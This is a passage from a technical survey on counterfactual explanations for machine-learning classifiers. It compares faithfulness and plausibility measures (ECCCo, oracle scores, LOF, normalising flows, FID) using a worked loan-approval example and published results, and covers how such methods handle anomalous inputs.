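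For developers, these errors can be the most useful output. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report that gradient-based image methods still often produce adversarial noise. Their alternative changes one learned feature at a time and counts a flip only if the decoded image changes the real classifier's decision and the intended feature has changed. They applied it to a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars, and found that a view down a receding track could change the decision, although the view has nothing to do with the type of car. Retraining to correct this raised the average accuracy across combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%.

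### Plausible but unfaithful counterfactuals

A counterfactual may reveal little about the classifier even when it is sharp and really changes the class. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a helper model such as REVISE's autoencoder takes over learning what realistic data look like. The classifier then affects the result mainly by determining where the search stops.

In the loan example, the loan model and the more sensible rule give the same scores on the line savings = income. A method whose generator produces only points on that line would therefore return (1, 1) to A under either model, and no applicant's counterfactual could reveal the loan model's negative weight on savings.

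With images, a helper model can also introduce changes that don't come from the classifier. In the faces used by Bender and colleagues, blond hair often occurs with female faces and heavy makeup, and some methods change all of these at once. The classifier may rely on them all, or the generator may have learned to change them together. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the same concern about an image method whose external encoder may not match the classifier being explained.

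Altmeyer and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual as one that behaves like a draw from the distribution of inputs that the classifier itself associates with the wanted class. They estimate this distribution with an energy function,

E(x | y′) = −(the classifier's raw score for class y′).

Inputs have low energy when the classifier treats them as typical of the class. Sampling starts from random inputs and repeatedly moves them towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between a counterfactual and these samples, and implausibility is the counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the class, with lower values better for both.

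Their method, ECCCo, searches for faithful counterfactuals without a helper model. It minimises

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′).

The first two terms are familiar from Wachter and colleagues. The third favours inputs that are typical of the wanted class, according to the classifier. The last, Ω, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible classes for each input. It uses held-out data to choose the classes so that the list includes the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Ω grows with the length of the list, which tends to be longer for inputs unlike the training data.

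An earlier method by Schut and colleagues also works without a helper model. It searches for counterfactuals that lower the classifier's own uncertainty, so it depends on reliable uncertainty estimates, which many networks lack. When Altmeyer and colleagues used it to turn an image of a 9 into a 7, the result looked like an adversarial example.

For the loan model, lower energy means a higher score, so ECCCo with Euclidean distance would move A in the direction (3, −1), through (0.8, 0.4) and beyond. Within the recorded range of 0 to 1.5, the highest-scoring applicant has an income of 1.5 and no savings, which shows the fault in the model. Under the more sensible rule, the highest-scoring applicant is (1.5, 1.5), and ECCCo would move A up the line. ECCCo gives a plausible answer only if the model has learned a plausible pattern.

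Altmeyer and colleagues found a similar contrast on California housing data. They compared an ensemble of ordinary neural networks with an ensemble of joint energy models, which are trained both to classify data and to generate it. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches a smaller space defined by the main directions of variation in the data.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
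|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter-style search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Joint energy ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Wachter-style search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

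REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally plausible for both ensembles, so a reader couldn't tell from their realism that one ensemble had learned the data much better than the other. ECCCo's implausibility, by contrast, fell from 1.94 for the weaker ensemble to 0.69 for the better one. On the joint energy ensemble, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo, which suggests that a helper model does less harm when the classifier has learned something similar about the data.

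The evidence for ECCCo is weaker on images. For a simple digit-recognition network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE, and the two methods tied for a convolutional network. The unfaithfulness measure also favours ECCCo, because the same energy function guides the search and generates the samples used to judge its counterfactuals. It needs the classifier's gradient, so it cannot score explanations of decision trees. ECCCo's counterfactuals also tend to be farther from the factual than those from a Wachter-style search.

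### Counterfactual training

If a faithful counterfactual is implausible, the fault lies in the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore propose changing the classifier instead of the explanation method. During training, they generate counterfactuals for some of the training examples and add two main terms to the usual classification loss. One compares each finished counterfactual x′ with a real example x⁺ of the wanted class:

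E(x⁺ | y′) − E(x′ | y′).

Reducing this difference makes the classifier score the real example as more typical of the class and the counterfactual as less typical. The other term trains the classifier on unfinished counterfactuals from early in each search, treating them as adversarial examples. These have barely changed from the original input, so the classifier should still give them their original class.

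In the loan model, suppose x′ is (0.8, 0.4) and x⁺, the average approved applicant on the line, is (1.25, 1.25). The difference between them is (0.45, 0.85), so an update from the first term raises the weight on savings almost twice as much as the weight on income. Repeated updates gradually remove the fault.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets against ordinary training of the same kind of network. They measured implausibility as the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the wanted class. This distance fell by about 6% on handwritten digits, 10% to 11% on three housing and credit datasets, and almost 60% on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. It did not change significantly on the Adult dataset, although a different measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 34% there. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that Adult's many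 categorical features made it hard to generate valid counterfactuals during training.

The method worked best with training counterfactuals generated by ECCCo. Counterfactuals from REVISE gave smaller improvements and sometimes made implausibility worse. This supports the argument about helper models, since a classifier can learn little about its own faults from examples that an autoencoder has made realistic.

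The trained classifiers were much more resistant to adversarial attacks, and their ordinary accuracy was largely unchanged on most datasets, but valid counterfactuals became harder to find. The share of searches that succeeded fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on credit-card default data. Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to recover some of these cases. Training also takes longer, and only someone who controls the classifier can use the method. It cannot help a person who wants to know why an existing model refused them, because retraining produces a different model.

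### What an applicant needs

People who want advice may care less about faithfulness than auditors do. A loan applicant, for example, needs a reachable state that will get the loan approved, and an accurate account of the model's faults may not help them find it. *Counterfactual Training* itself says that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans.

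For applicant A, the less faithful counterfactual, (1, 1), is better advice than (0.8, 0.4), because only (1, 1) meets that standard. It is also safer if the lender corrects the model before A applies again, since both the current model and the more sensible rule approve it. The more sensible rule would refuse every point on ECCCo's path from A within the recorded range of incomes, because income and savings never add up to 2 there.

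## Measuring validity, sparsity and plausibility

For applicant A, (0.8, 0.4) scores better on distance and (1, 1) scores better on realism. Comparisons between methods average such scores over many inputs, so the ranking of methods depends on the choice of measure. Every common measure also gives good scores to some poor counterfactuals.

### Validity and the oracle score

For n explained inputs, validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the wanted prediction:

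validity = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x′) = y′],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Higher is better. Some formulas count any change of prediction instead. Under such a formula, a 9 that should have become a 7 is a success even if the classifier calls the result a 4.

Failed searches also distort the other averages. They often leave x′ near x, so including them makes a method's average distance look small. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with an exact solver that finds the closest valid counterfactual. On German credit data with a random forest, the solver's average distance was 1.69, while FeatureTweak's was 0.57. But only 52% of FeatureTweak's results were valid, and some of the competing tree methods also broke the encoding of categorical features, which the solver preserved. *FlowCF* avoids the distortion from failed searches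 by averaging over valid counterfactuals only. That can make a method look better than it is if it succeeds only on easy inputs near the boundary, so a reader needs the validity figure alongside the distance.

Validity cannot distinguish a real change of class from an adversarial one, since both flip the prediction. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, therefore proposed the oracle score, which uses a second, separately trained classifier o:

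oracle score = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x′) = o(x′)].

A higher score is better. The score relies on the assumption that a tiny adversarial change exploits one model's peculiarities and rarely fools another. If the second classifier for the loan data uses the more sensible rule, income + savings − 2 ≥ 0, it rejects (0.8, 0.4) and accepts (1, 1). If the second classifier has learned the same negative weight on savings as the loan model, it accepts both. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may work on both classifiers, and a low score may also reflect a poor oracle.

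*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) adapts the idea to models that predict a number, such as a person's age. Its score is the average absolute difference between the two models' predictions, so lower is better. Ha and Bender retrained every layer of the second model, because shared layers could have given both models the same weaknesses.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, multiply the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the wanted class. The product reflects the classifiers' confidence, but it can hide disagreement between them. If both assign a probability of 0.71, the product is about 0.5, the same as if one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.51.

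### Sparsity

The usual sparsity score counts the features that differ:

‖x − x′‖₀ = Σ 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ].

Sparsity can be measured as the number of features a counterfactual changes, or as that number divided by the total number of features. Lower is better for both, although the name "sparsity" suggests the opposite. *FlowCF* reports separate fractions for numerical and categorical features, which can differ greatly from the combined fraction. If an applicant has four numerical and 16 categorical features, and a counterfactual changes only the four numerical ones, the combined fraction is 0.20 but the numerical fraction is 1.00.

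Sparsity is the number of features changed, so a rise of £1 and a rise of £50,000 count the same. DiCE's almost ninefold increase in one person's capital gain gets the best possible sparsity because no other feature changed. A proximity score measures the size of the change.

For images, the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of sparsity because a single pixel rarely means anything to a viewer. Moving a digit slightly to one side changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same, while an adversarial attack may need to change only one pixel. Distances have a similar problem. Hvilshøj and colleagues show two counterfactuals meant to turn a 7 into a 9. The one that still looks like a 7 scores about ten times better on the sum of the L1 and L2 distances than the one that looks like a 9.

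Ha and Bender give the opposite case. Adding glasses to a face alters many pixels, yet a person understands it as one change. Their counterfactuals often added glasses to raise the age that a model predicted for a face. When Ha and Bender used an image editor to add glasses to other photographs, the predicted age rose by seven years on average.

They therefore count changes in meaning. A separate network predicts 40 attributes of each face, such as whether the person is smiling, and the score is the average number of attributes that change. A second score compares the internal features, u and u′, that a face-recognition network computes for the two images:

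face similarity = u · u′ / (‖u‖ ‖u′‖).

Fewer changed attributes and higher similarity are better. Both scores depend on the networks that supply them, and the attribute count covers only attributes on the list. A necessary change can also make both scores worse. Ageing alters the shape of a face, so a convincing older version should look somewhat less like the original. Ha and Bender's pixel-based method changed 2.68 attributes on average, and the recognition network matched 93% of the faces to the originals. Their latent-space method changed 3.61 attributes and 80% of the faces matched, but its age predictions agreed better with the second model.

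Hvilshøj and colleagues propose another replacement, the Label Variation Score. For each label l, a separate classifier oₗ predicts that label before and after the change, and the score averages the difference between the two predictions:

LVSₗ = (1/n) · Σ JS[oₗ(x), oₗ(x′)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The score should be high for the counterfactual's target label and low for unrelated labels. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested it on artificial images whose class depended only on a row of ten pixels in the top left corner. Each image also contained a handwritten digit unrelated to the class. A generative method left the digit's label unchanged and scored zero for it, while two gradient-based methods altered the digit as well. The measure requires a dataset with several labels per image.

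### Outlier detectors

Plausibility has many more competing measures than validity or sparsity. A catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, divides them into direct tests of whether x′ is an outlier and distances from x′ to real data.

The local outlier factor (LOF) is a direct test based on local density. For a point p and a neighbour o, the reachability distance is the larger of two numbers, the distance from p to o and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The density at p is

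ρ(p) = 1 / (average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours),

and the outlier factor is

LOF(p) = (average ρ of those k neighbours) / ρ(p).

An LOF value near 1 is normal, and a higher value suggests an outlier. If p's average reachability distance is 0.3 and each neighbour's is 0.1, then LOF(p) = 3.

As Delaney and colleagues point out, LOF does not use class labels. If a tiny change makes a network misclassify a 9 as a 7, the altered image still has ordinary 9s around it, so it gets a normal score, near 1. Fitting LOF only to real 7s corrects this, because the altered 9 is far from them. Bilkhoo and colleagues fit LOF to the target class, score each counterfactual +1 if it is normal and −1 if it is an outlier, and average the scores. An average of 0.38 means that LOF classed 69% of the counterfactuals as normal. A slight outlier lowers this average as much as an absurd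 one.

LOF may also fail to distinguish between methods. In *FCx* (2026), almost all the compared methods scored close to 1, though scores were higher on two large datasets with many features. Because LOF compares a point only with its neighbours, a counterfactual inside a small, dense group of faulty records can also look normal.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random. Each tree repeatedly chooses a feature and a threshold until it has separated the point from the rest. Outliers usually need fewer cuts. If h(x) is the number of cuts in one tree and E[h(x)] is the average over the trees, the anomaly score is

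s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

where c(n) is the average path length expected for a tree built from n points. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A point that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, while one that takes five cuts scores 0.71 and looks more anomalous. Some software reverses the scale so that higher scores are better.

Because each cut uses only one feature, the forest detects extreme values more easily than unusual combinations. An income of 0.8 and savings of 0.4 are each common among the lender's applicants, so a tree may need many cuts to isolate (0.8, 0.4), even if the combination is unusual. The scores can also bunch together. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports scores on a reversed scale for three methods on one dataset, and all three fell between 0.98 and 1.00. For the same methods, a distance based on dynamic time warping, which stretches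 two series to align them, ranged from 0.19 to 2.40.

### Distances to real cases

A simpler measure is the average distance from x′ to its k nearest training examples:

closeness(x′) = (1/k) · Σ ‖x′ − xⱼ‖, for the k nearest examples xⱼ.

A smaller distance is better. Restricting the examples to the wanted class makes a large difference for adversarial changes. If the lender's records lay exactly on the line savings = income, the nearest record to (0.8, 0.4) would be (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.28 away. But the model refuses the applicant at (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest approved applicant is at (1, 1), which is 0.63 away.

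A copied training example gets a perfect score of zero if k = 1, however far it is from the factual. A realistic but rare case scores badly because few people resemble it. The score also depends on the distance function. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises the field for defaulting to generic functions such as the Euclidean distance, and calls for measures that rely more on uncertainty estimates.

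The trust scores that Delaney and colleagues used for digits are ratios of two such distances:

trust score = d_other / d_pred.

Here d_pred is the average distance from x′ to its nearest examples of the predicted class, and d_other is the same distance for the closest other class. Higher scores are better. With one neighbour from each class, (0.8, 0.4) has a low score of 0.28 / 0.63 = 0.45 because it lies closer to refused applicants than to the predicted class.

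The ratio does not reflect absolute distance, so an input far from all the data can still get a good score. For example, an applicant whose income and savings are both 3, twice the highest values in the records, is 2.12 from the nearest approved case and 2.83 from the nearest refused one, which gives a trust score of 1.33.

### Density under a normalising flow

Run from data to noise, a normalising flow h gives an input's exact density under the model:

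log p(x′) = log p_noise(h(x′)) + log |det ∂h/∂x′|.

The first term is the log-density of the resulting noise. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around x′. Higher values are better. If a flow learned the lender's band perfectly, moving z spreads away from the line would lower the log-density by z²/2. The point (0.8, 0.4) is 2.83 spreads away, so its log-density is 4 below that of a point on the line, and the density there is about 55 times lower.

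Log-densities are comparable only when the features are measured on the same scale. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds lowers every log-density by 6.9, which is more than the gap between (0.8, 0.4) and the line. Categorical features are also a problem, because a flow needs continuous inputs. The CEL benchmark by Furman and colleagues converts categories into continuous values before fitting the flow.

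When there are many features, a point can also have high density and still be unlike typical data. For example, if 784 independent coordinates are each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the all-zero point has a log-density 392 above the average for random draws, but a draw almost never lands near it.

Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that generative models can assign high likelihood to data unlike their training data. In one test, a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Delaney and colleagues cite this work as a warning about using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs. A high log-density is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual image is realistic, though the problem may be smaller for tabular data with few features.

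### Autoencoder ratios and Fréchet Inception Distance

An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar inputs better than strange ones. *Fair Recourse for All* therefore uses the reconstruction error, ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖², as a plausibility score, with lower values better. The paper that introduced CFProto proposed two ratios that also take the class into account. Suppose a method changes an image from class p to class q. Let AE_p and AE_q be autoencoders trained on one class each, and AE one trained on all classes. Then

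IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_q(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_p(x′)‖² + ε),

IM2 = ‖AE_q(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means that the new class's autoencoder rebuilds x′ better than the old class's does. A low IM2 means that the new class's autoencoder and the general one give similar reconstructions.

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) first tested both ratios. They trained the autoencoders on handwritten digits, then computed the ratios for real digits of the target class, which stood in for ideal counterfactuals, and for random images from another dataset, EMNIST, which stood in for bad ones. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups but IM2 did not, so they left IM2 out of their evaluation.

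Hvilshøj and colleagues found that a nearly black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8. The black image contains little for the two autoencoders to reconstruct differently, so the numerator is tiny. They also found that darkening images generally lowered IM2, so a method could improve its score by erasing information. IM1 has a milder problem, because some classes are easier to reconstruct than others. Of two similarly realistic counterfactuals for a 1, the one that became a 7 scored twice as well as the one that became a 0.

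Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. A network converts each image into a list of features, and the measure compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better, and identical sets score zero, so a method that returned every input unchanged would get a perfect score against the original images. An adversarial method comes close to doing this. A generator that produced realistic images at random, regardless of its input, could also score well, since FID does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which factual.

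Hvilshøj and colleagues compared the measures on three methods, using handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The first method, a gradient search that followed Wachter and colleagues, made the smallest changes. The second, CFProto, added guidance from an autoencoder, and the third was a generative method that used an invertible network. Hvilshøj and colleagues calculated FID with the features of a small classifier because their images were smaller than the standard network's input size.

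| Images | Method | L1 + L2 distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gradient search | 16 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits | CFProto | 43 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits | Generative method | 99 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces | Gradient search | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces | CFProto | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces | Generative method | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

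On the digits, the gradient search had the best FID, although its images were harder to recognise as the target class. The generative method had the best oracle score. On the faces, FID agreed with the oracle score, but IM1 and IM2 were nearly the same for all three methods and slightly better for the gradient search. Only the oracle score was better for the more realistic images on both datasets. These results are less reliable for comparing methods than for comparing measures, because the generative method explained its own network while the other two explained an ordinary classifier.

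IM2 also depends on how the pixels are scaled. For the same digit counterfactuals, the generative method's IM2 × 100 was 0.17 with pixels scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1.47 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. CFProto scored 0.53 on the first scale, so comparing that with the generative method's 1.47 would wrongly favor CFProto. Hvilshøj and colleagues think the difference in scaling helps explain a roughly tenfold gap between the IM2 scores in two published papers.

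### Circular scores

A plausibility score built on a generative model can favour methods that use a similar model. Suppose a flow estimates the log-density of x′ as the true value plus an error, e(x′). A method that searches for high estimated density moves towards plausible inputs, but also towards inputs where e is large and positive. If an evaluator uses the same flow, this error raises the plausibility score. Evaluating with a separately trained flow reduces the problem, but two flows with the same design and training data may make similar errors.

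The CEL benchmark carries this risk. Its plausibility score is the log-density under a masked autoregressive flow fitted to the inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. PPCEF, one of the methods it compares, also uses a flow to find counterfactuals with high density. Two people worked on both PPCEF and the benchmark, which cites the PPCEF paper to justify its choice of flow. PPCEF got high plausibility scores, but so did C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of PPCEF's result came from using the same kind of model as the score.

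A method that uses an autoencoder does not necessarily score well on IM1, a metric built from autoencoders. CFProto uses an autoencoder to guide its search on digit images, but in experiments by Schut and colleagues its average IM1 was 1.12, where lower is better. An adversarial attack scored 1.11, and their own method, which uses no autoencoder, scored 0.98.

Outlier detectors can create the same circularity. Khouna and colleagues got a 100% pass rate when they used one detector both to produce counterfactuals and to check them. A different kind of measure gives a better check. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) tests a density-based method with LOF and an isolation forest. It warns against treating either as a gold standard, partly because it mainly aims to keep counterfactuals valid across several plausible models. All of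 these detectors also learn from the available data, so a gap in the records can cause errors in all of them at once.

### Measures that work in pairs

Four possible counterfactuals for applicant A show which measures complement each other. The oracle is again the more sensible rule, and the last column shows how far each one's log-density falls below that of a point on the line.

| Income, savings | Loan model | Oracle | Features changed | Distance from A | Loss of log-density |
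|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.40 | Approves | Refuses | 2 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| 0.93, 0.79 | Approves | Refuses | 2 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | Approves | Approves | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1.40, 1.40 | Approves | Approves | 2 | 1.27 | 0 |

All four have the same validity and sparsity. Using validity together with the oracle score reveals both adversarial flips, including (0.93, 0.79), which would probably pass a density check. Without a good oracle, using validity with a LOF fitted to the wanted class can still catch flips that remain among cases of the old class. For images, Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting FID with either the oracle score or the Label Variation Score.

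(1.40, 1.40) gets top marks on both the oracle score and log-density, even though it requires almost twice as much change from A as (1, 1) does. Measuring proximity alongside plausibility identifies such realistic but distant samples. The distance should be compared with a reference, such as the distance to the nearest real case of the wanted class, because a large distance may mean that no plausible counterfactual is closer. For faces, FID can be paired with face similarity in the same way, since a generator that replaced each person with a realistic stranger would score well on FID but poorly on face similarity.

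## What each route does with an anomalous input

Applicant A's record was on the data manifold, so any implausibility in A's counterfactual came from the search. Applicant B's record is about five spreads from the line savings = income before the search begins. A small change leaves most of that distance in place, while a realistic counterfactual has to bring the record to the line as well as change the decision.

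### The shortest possible repair

Let D(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point on the data manifold. If a counterfactual x′ is on the manifold, it can't be closer to x than that nearest point, so d(x, x′) ≥ D(x).

The triangle inequality extends this to counterfactuals that are only near the manifold. Let m be the manifold point nearest to x′. Going from x to m by way of x′ is at least as long as going there directly:

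d(x, m) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, m).

The left side is at least D(x), and the last term is D(x′), which gives

D(x′) ≥ D(x) − d(x, x′).

A change can therefore bring an input closer to the line by at most the length of the change. B is 0.49 from the line, so any counterfactual within 0.1 of B is still at least 0.39, or 3.9 spreads, from the line. A lender who accepts counterfactuals up to two spreads from the line has to allow a change of at least 0.29 to B.

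The same argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the Manhattan distance and the number of changed features. If every realistic record differs from x in at least five features, a counterfactual that changes only four cannot be realistic. Sparsity and plausibility therefore conflict more for a badly corrupted record than for an ordinary one.

This limit ignores the decision. If the model refuses all the realistic records near x, a plausible counterfactual has to go farther still.

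### Two answers for applicant B

B's score is −0.3, so the shortest step to the boundary has length 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. It ends at (0.59, −0.23), 5.8 spreads from the line, compared with 4.9 for B's own record. A step of the same length toward the line could have brought B to 4.0 spreads. But the loan score rises fastest when income goes up and savings go down, which for B is almost directly away from the data.

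A generative method whose decoder produces only points on the line returns (1, 1) for B, the same counterfactual as for A. This point is 1.30 from B, almost 14 times as far as the smallest change that flips the prediction.

| Point | Income, savings | Loan score | Spreads from the line | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's record | 0.50, −0.20 | −0.3 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Smallest flip | 0.59, −0.23 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.09 |
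| Nearest point on the line | 0.15, 0.15 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Generative counterfactual | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |

The change to (1, 1) combines a repair of 0.49, which moves B to the nearest point on the line, with a class change of 1.20, which moves B from there to the approved part of the line. The two moves are at right angles, so the total distance is 1.30 rather than their sum, 1.69. B sees only the total change, a rise of 0.5 in income and 1.2 in savings, and cannot tell how much of it concerns the loan and how much the strange record.

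The difference matters if B's savings figure is a typing error. Suppose B raises income to 0.59, as the smallest flip suggests, and the lender then corrects the savings to 0.5. The score falls to −0.73 and the model rejects the application. B would still get the loan at (1, 1), but might spend years saving to reach that point when a phone call could correct the error. The smallest flip is more useful to the lender's developers, because it shows that B came close to approval partly because of the low savings.

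### Random search and anomalous values

Growing Spheres would return almost the same point as the exact solution for B. With many features, a random search tends to make an anomalous input stranger. A random step is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, including the direction back to the data. If the manifold has few dimensions compared with the input space, a random step of length r changes the distance from the data to about

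√(D(x)² + r²).

A step as long as the input's original distance from the data would therefore leave it about 1.4 times as far away. The greedy pass that follows can only restore the original input's values, including the anomalous ones.

DiCE's random search draws new values from each feature's permitted range, so it can repair an out-of-range value by chance. This is unlikely to help B at first. If the permitted range is 0 to 1.5, replacing B's savings with any permitted value lowers the score. The only copies that flip in the first round have an income above 0.6 and savings still at −0.2, and they are between 5.7 and 12 spreads from the line.

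B's short distance to the boundary fits earlier evidence that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to a neural network's decision boundaries than familiar ones do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) bases a detection method on this tendency. The method finds a counterfactual for each of the other classes, averages the input's distances to them, and divides by the input's distance from the mean of the training data. A low result marks the input as unfamiliar. To save time, the method measures these distances between the network's internal features instead of between the images.

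With a network trained on 100 classes of small photographs, this score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 97%, while the eight other detectors reached at most 83%. With a ten-class network, it roughly matched the best of them. Because of the division, the score depends on more than closeness to the boundary.

One exception to the pattern is an applicant with an income of 1.4 and savings of −0.2, who is 11 spreads from the line and 0.76 from the loan model's boundary. Every applicant on the line is closer to the boundary than that, so even the smallest change that flips this applicant's decision would be large.

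### Showing the repair as a separate step

A generative method could show B the repair before the class change. An autoencoder's reconstruction of the input is close to such a repair, since it is usually nearer to the training data than the input is. The explanation would have two stages, from the input to its reconstruction and from there to the counterfactual. For B, the first stage would be the move to (0.15, 0.15), a warning that the record does not fit the others and needs checking. The second would be the move to (1, 1), which shows what would change the loan decision.

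Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, make a related argument for separating the two questions. When a model is uncertain about an input, its prediction may depend on accidents of training such as the random starting weights, and so may any explanation of that prediction. They recommend explaining the uncertainty instead. Their method, CLUE, searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder to

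minimise H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x) over z,

where H is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input g(z). The wanted class does not appear in this objective, so the result is a similar input about which the model is more certain. In one example, CLUE corrected the lower part of an unusual digit. A step in input space that also reduced the uncertainty made the digit look noisy.

A reconstruction usually changes every feature slightly, even for an ordinary input, so a user also needs to know which changes matter. For tabular data, Antorán and colleagues highlight every change of category, but they highlight a numerical feature only if its percentile in the training data shifts by at least 15 points.

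Reconstruction can also leave an anomalous input unchanged. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reproduce inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. In one of their examples, the data lie on the same diagonal line as the lender's, and a simple autoencoder learns to copy every point on that line, including points far beyond the last record. Reconstruction would therefore leave an applicant with an income and savings of 3 unchanged, and the explanation would report a repair of zero, although the nearest record is 2.12 away. In experiments with nonlinear autoencoders, they also found almost perfect reconstruction in regions that contained no training data.

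For the lender, checking the latent code would catch this case, because a code of 3 is outside the training range of 0 to 1.5. It would miss B, whose code of 0.15 is within that range, but B's large reconstruction error would reveal it. These two checks may not work as well together in more complex models. Bouman and Heskes warn that distances and densities in latent space do not always reveal anomalies either.

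Repair may also be impossible if the anomalous feature has to stay fixed. No point on the recorded part of the line has B's savings of −0.2. MCCE would keep that value and might choose an income of 1, because approved applicants with the lowest savings earn about that much. The result, (1, −0.2), would be 8.5 spreads from the line. The savings come from B's record and the income from another applicant's, but the combination is more anomalous than B's original record.

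### Two-step counterfactuals

Keshtmand and colleagues divide the path back to the data differently. In one example, the first step corrects the colour, which they treat as irrelevant to the classifier's task, by turning a purple hexagon blue. The second step corrects the shape by turning the blue hexagon into a blue circle, one of the shapes in the training data.

For tabular data, the method works as follows:

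1. Use principal component analysis to describe the training data by its main directions of variation.
2. Find a small set of components that predicts the class well, and treat the remaining components as irrelevant to the class.
3. Fit a probability distribution to each set.
4. Change the anomalous input to make it more probable under one distribution, then under the other.

In a two-dimensional test, the training data form two clusters, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the anomalous point starts at (0, 2). It moves down until its height is normal, then sideways into one of the clusters. A large change in the first step means the point was unusual in ways unrelated to the class. If the second step makes a large change, the point lacked the features of any known class. The steps can also run in the other order.

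Keshtmand and colleagues tested this method and ordinary counterfactual methods, which are designed to change a classifier's prediction, on anomalous inputs from five medical and chemical datasets. They measured realism with the AUROC for telling familiar cases from the counterfactuals, where 1 means the two are completely distinguishable and 0.5 means they are indistinguishable by this measure.

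| Dataset | Two-step method | CFProto | Wachter-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Heart | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Thyroid | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Cardio | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

On the wine data, the Wachter-style search left every anomalous input recognisably anomalous, and CFProto did little better. On the thyroid data, the two-step counterfactuals were much harder to recognise as anomalous than those from the other methods. All three methods did poorly on the cardio data. Some of this variation may be due to how unusual the inputs were to begin with.

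Keshtmand and colleagues treat lower values as better throughout, but a value far below 0.5 does not mean that the counterfactuals are realistic. The value of 0.05 on the diabetes data means that the counterfactuals nearly always looked more typical than real cases, probably because the search keeps moving towards the densest part of the data. The comparison also favours the two-step method, because that method directly maximises the kind of probability that improves the score.

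The benefit of separating the steps was clearer for distance. When Keshtmand and colleagues replaced the two distributions with one, the average Manhattan distance rose from 3.6 to 10.6 on the thyroid data and from 10.9 to 19.5 on the cardio data. Their method for choosing components examines many combinations, so it suits datasets with few features.

### Images that a classifier finds unfamiliar

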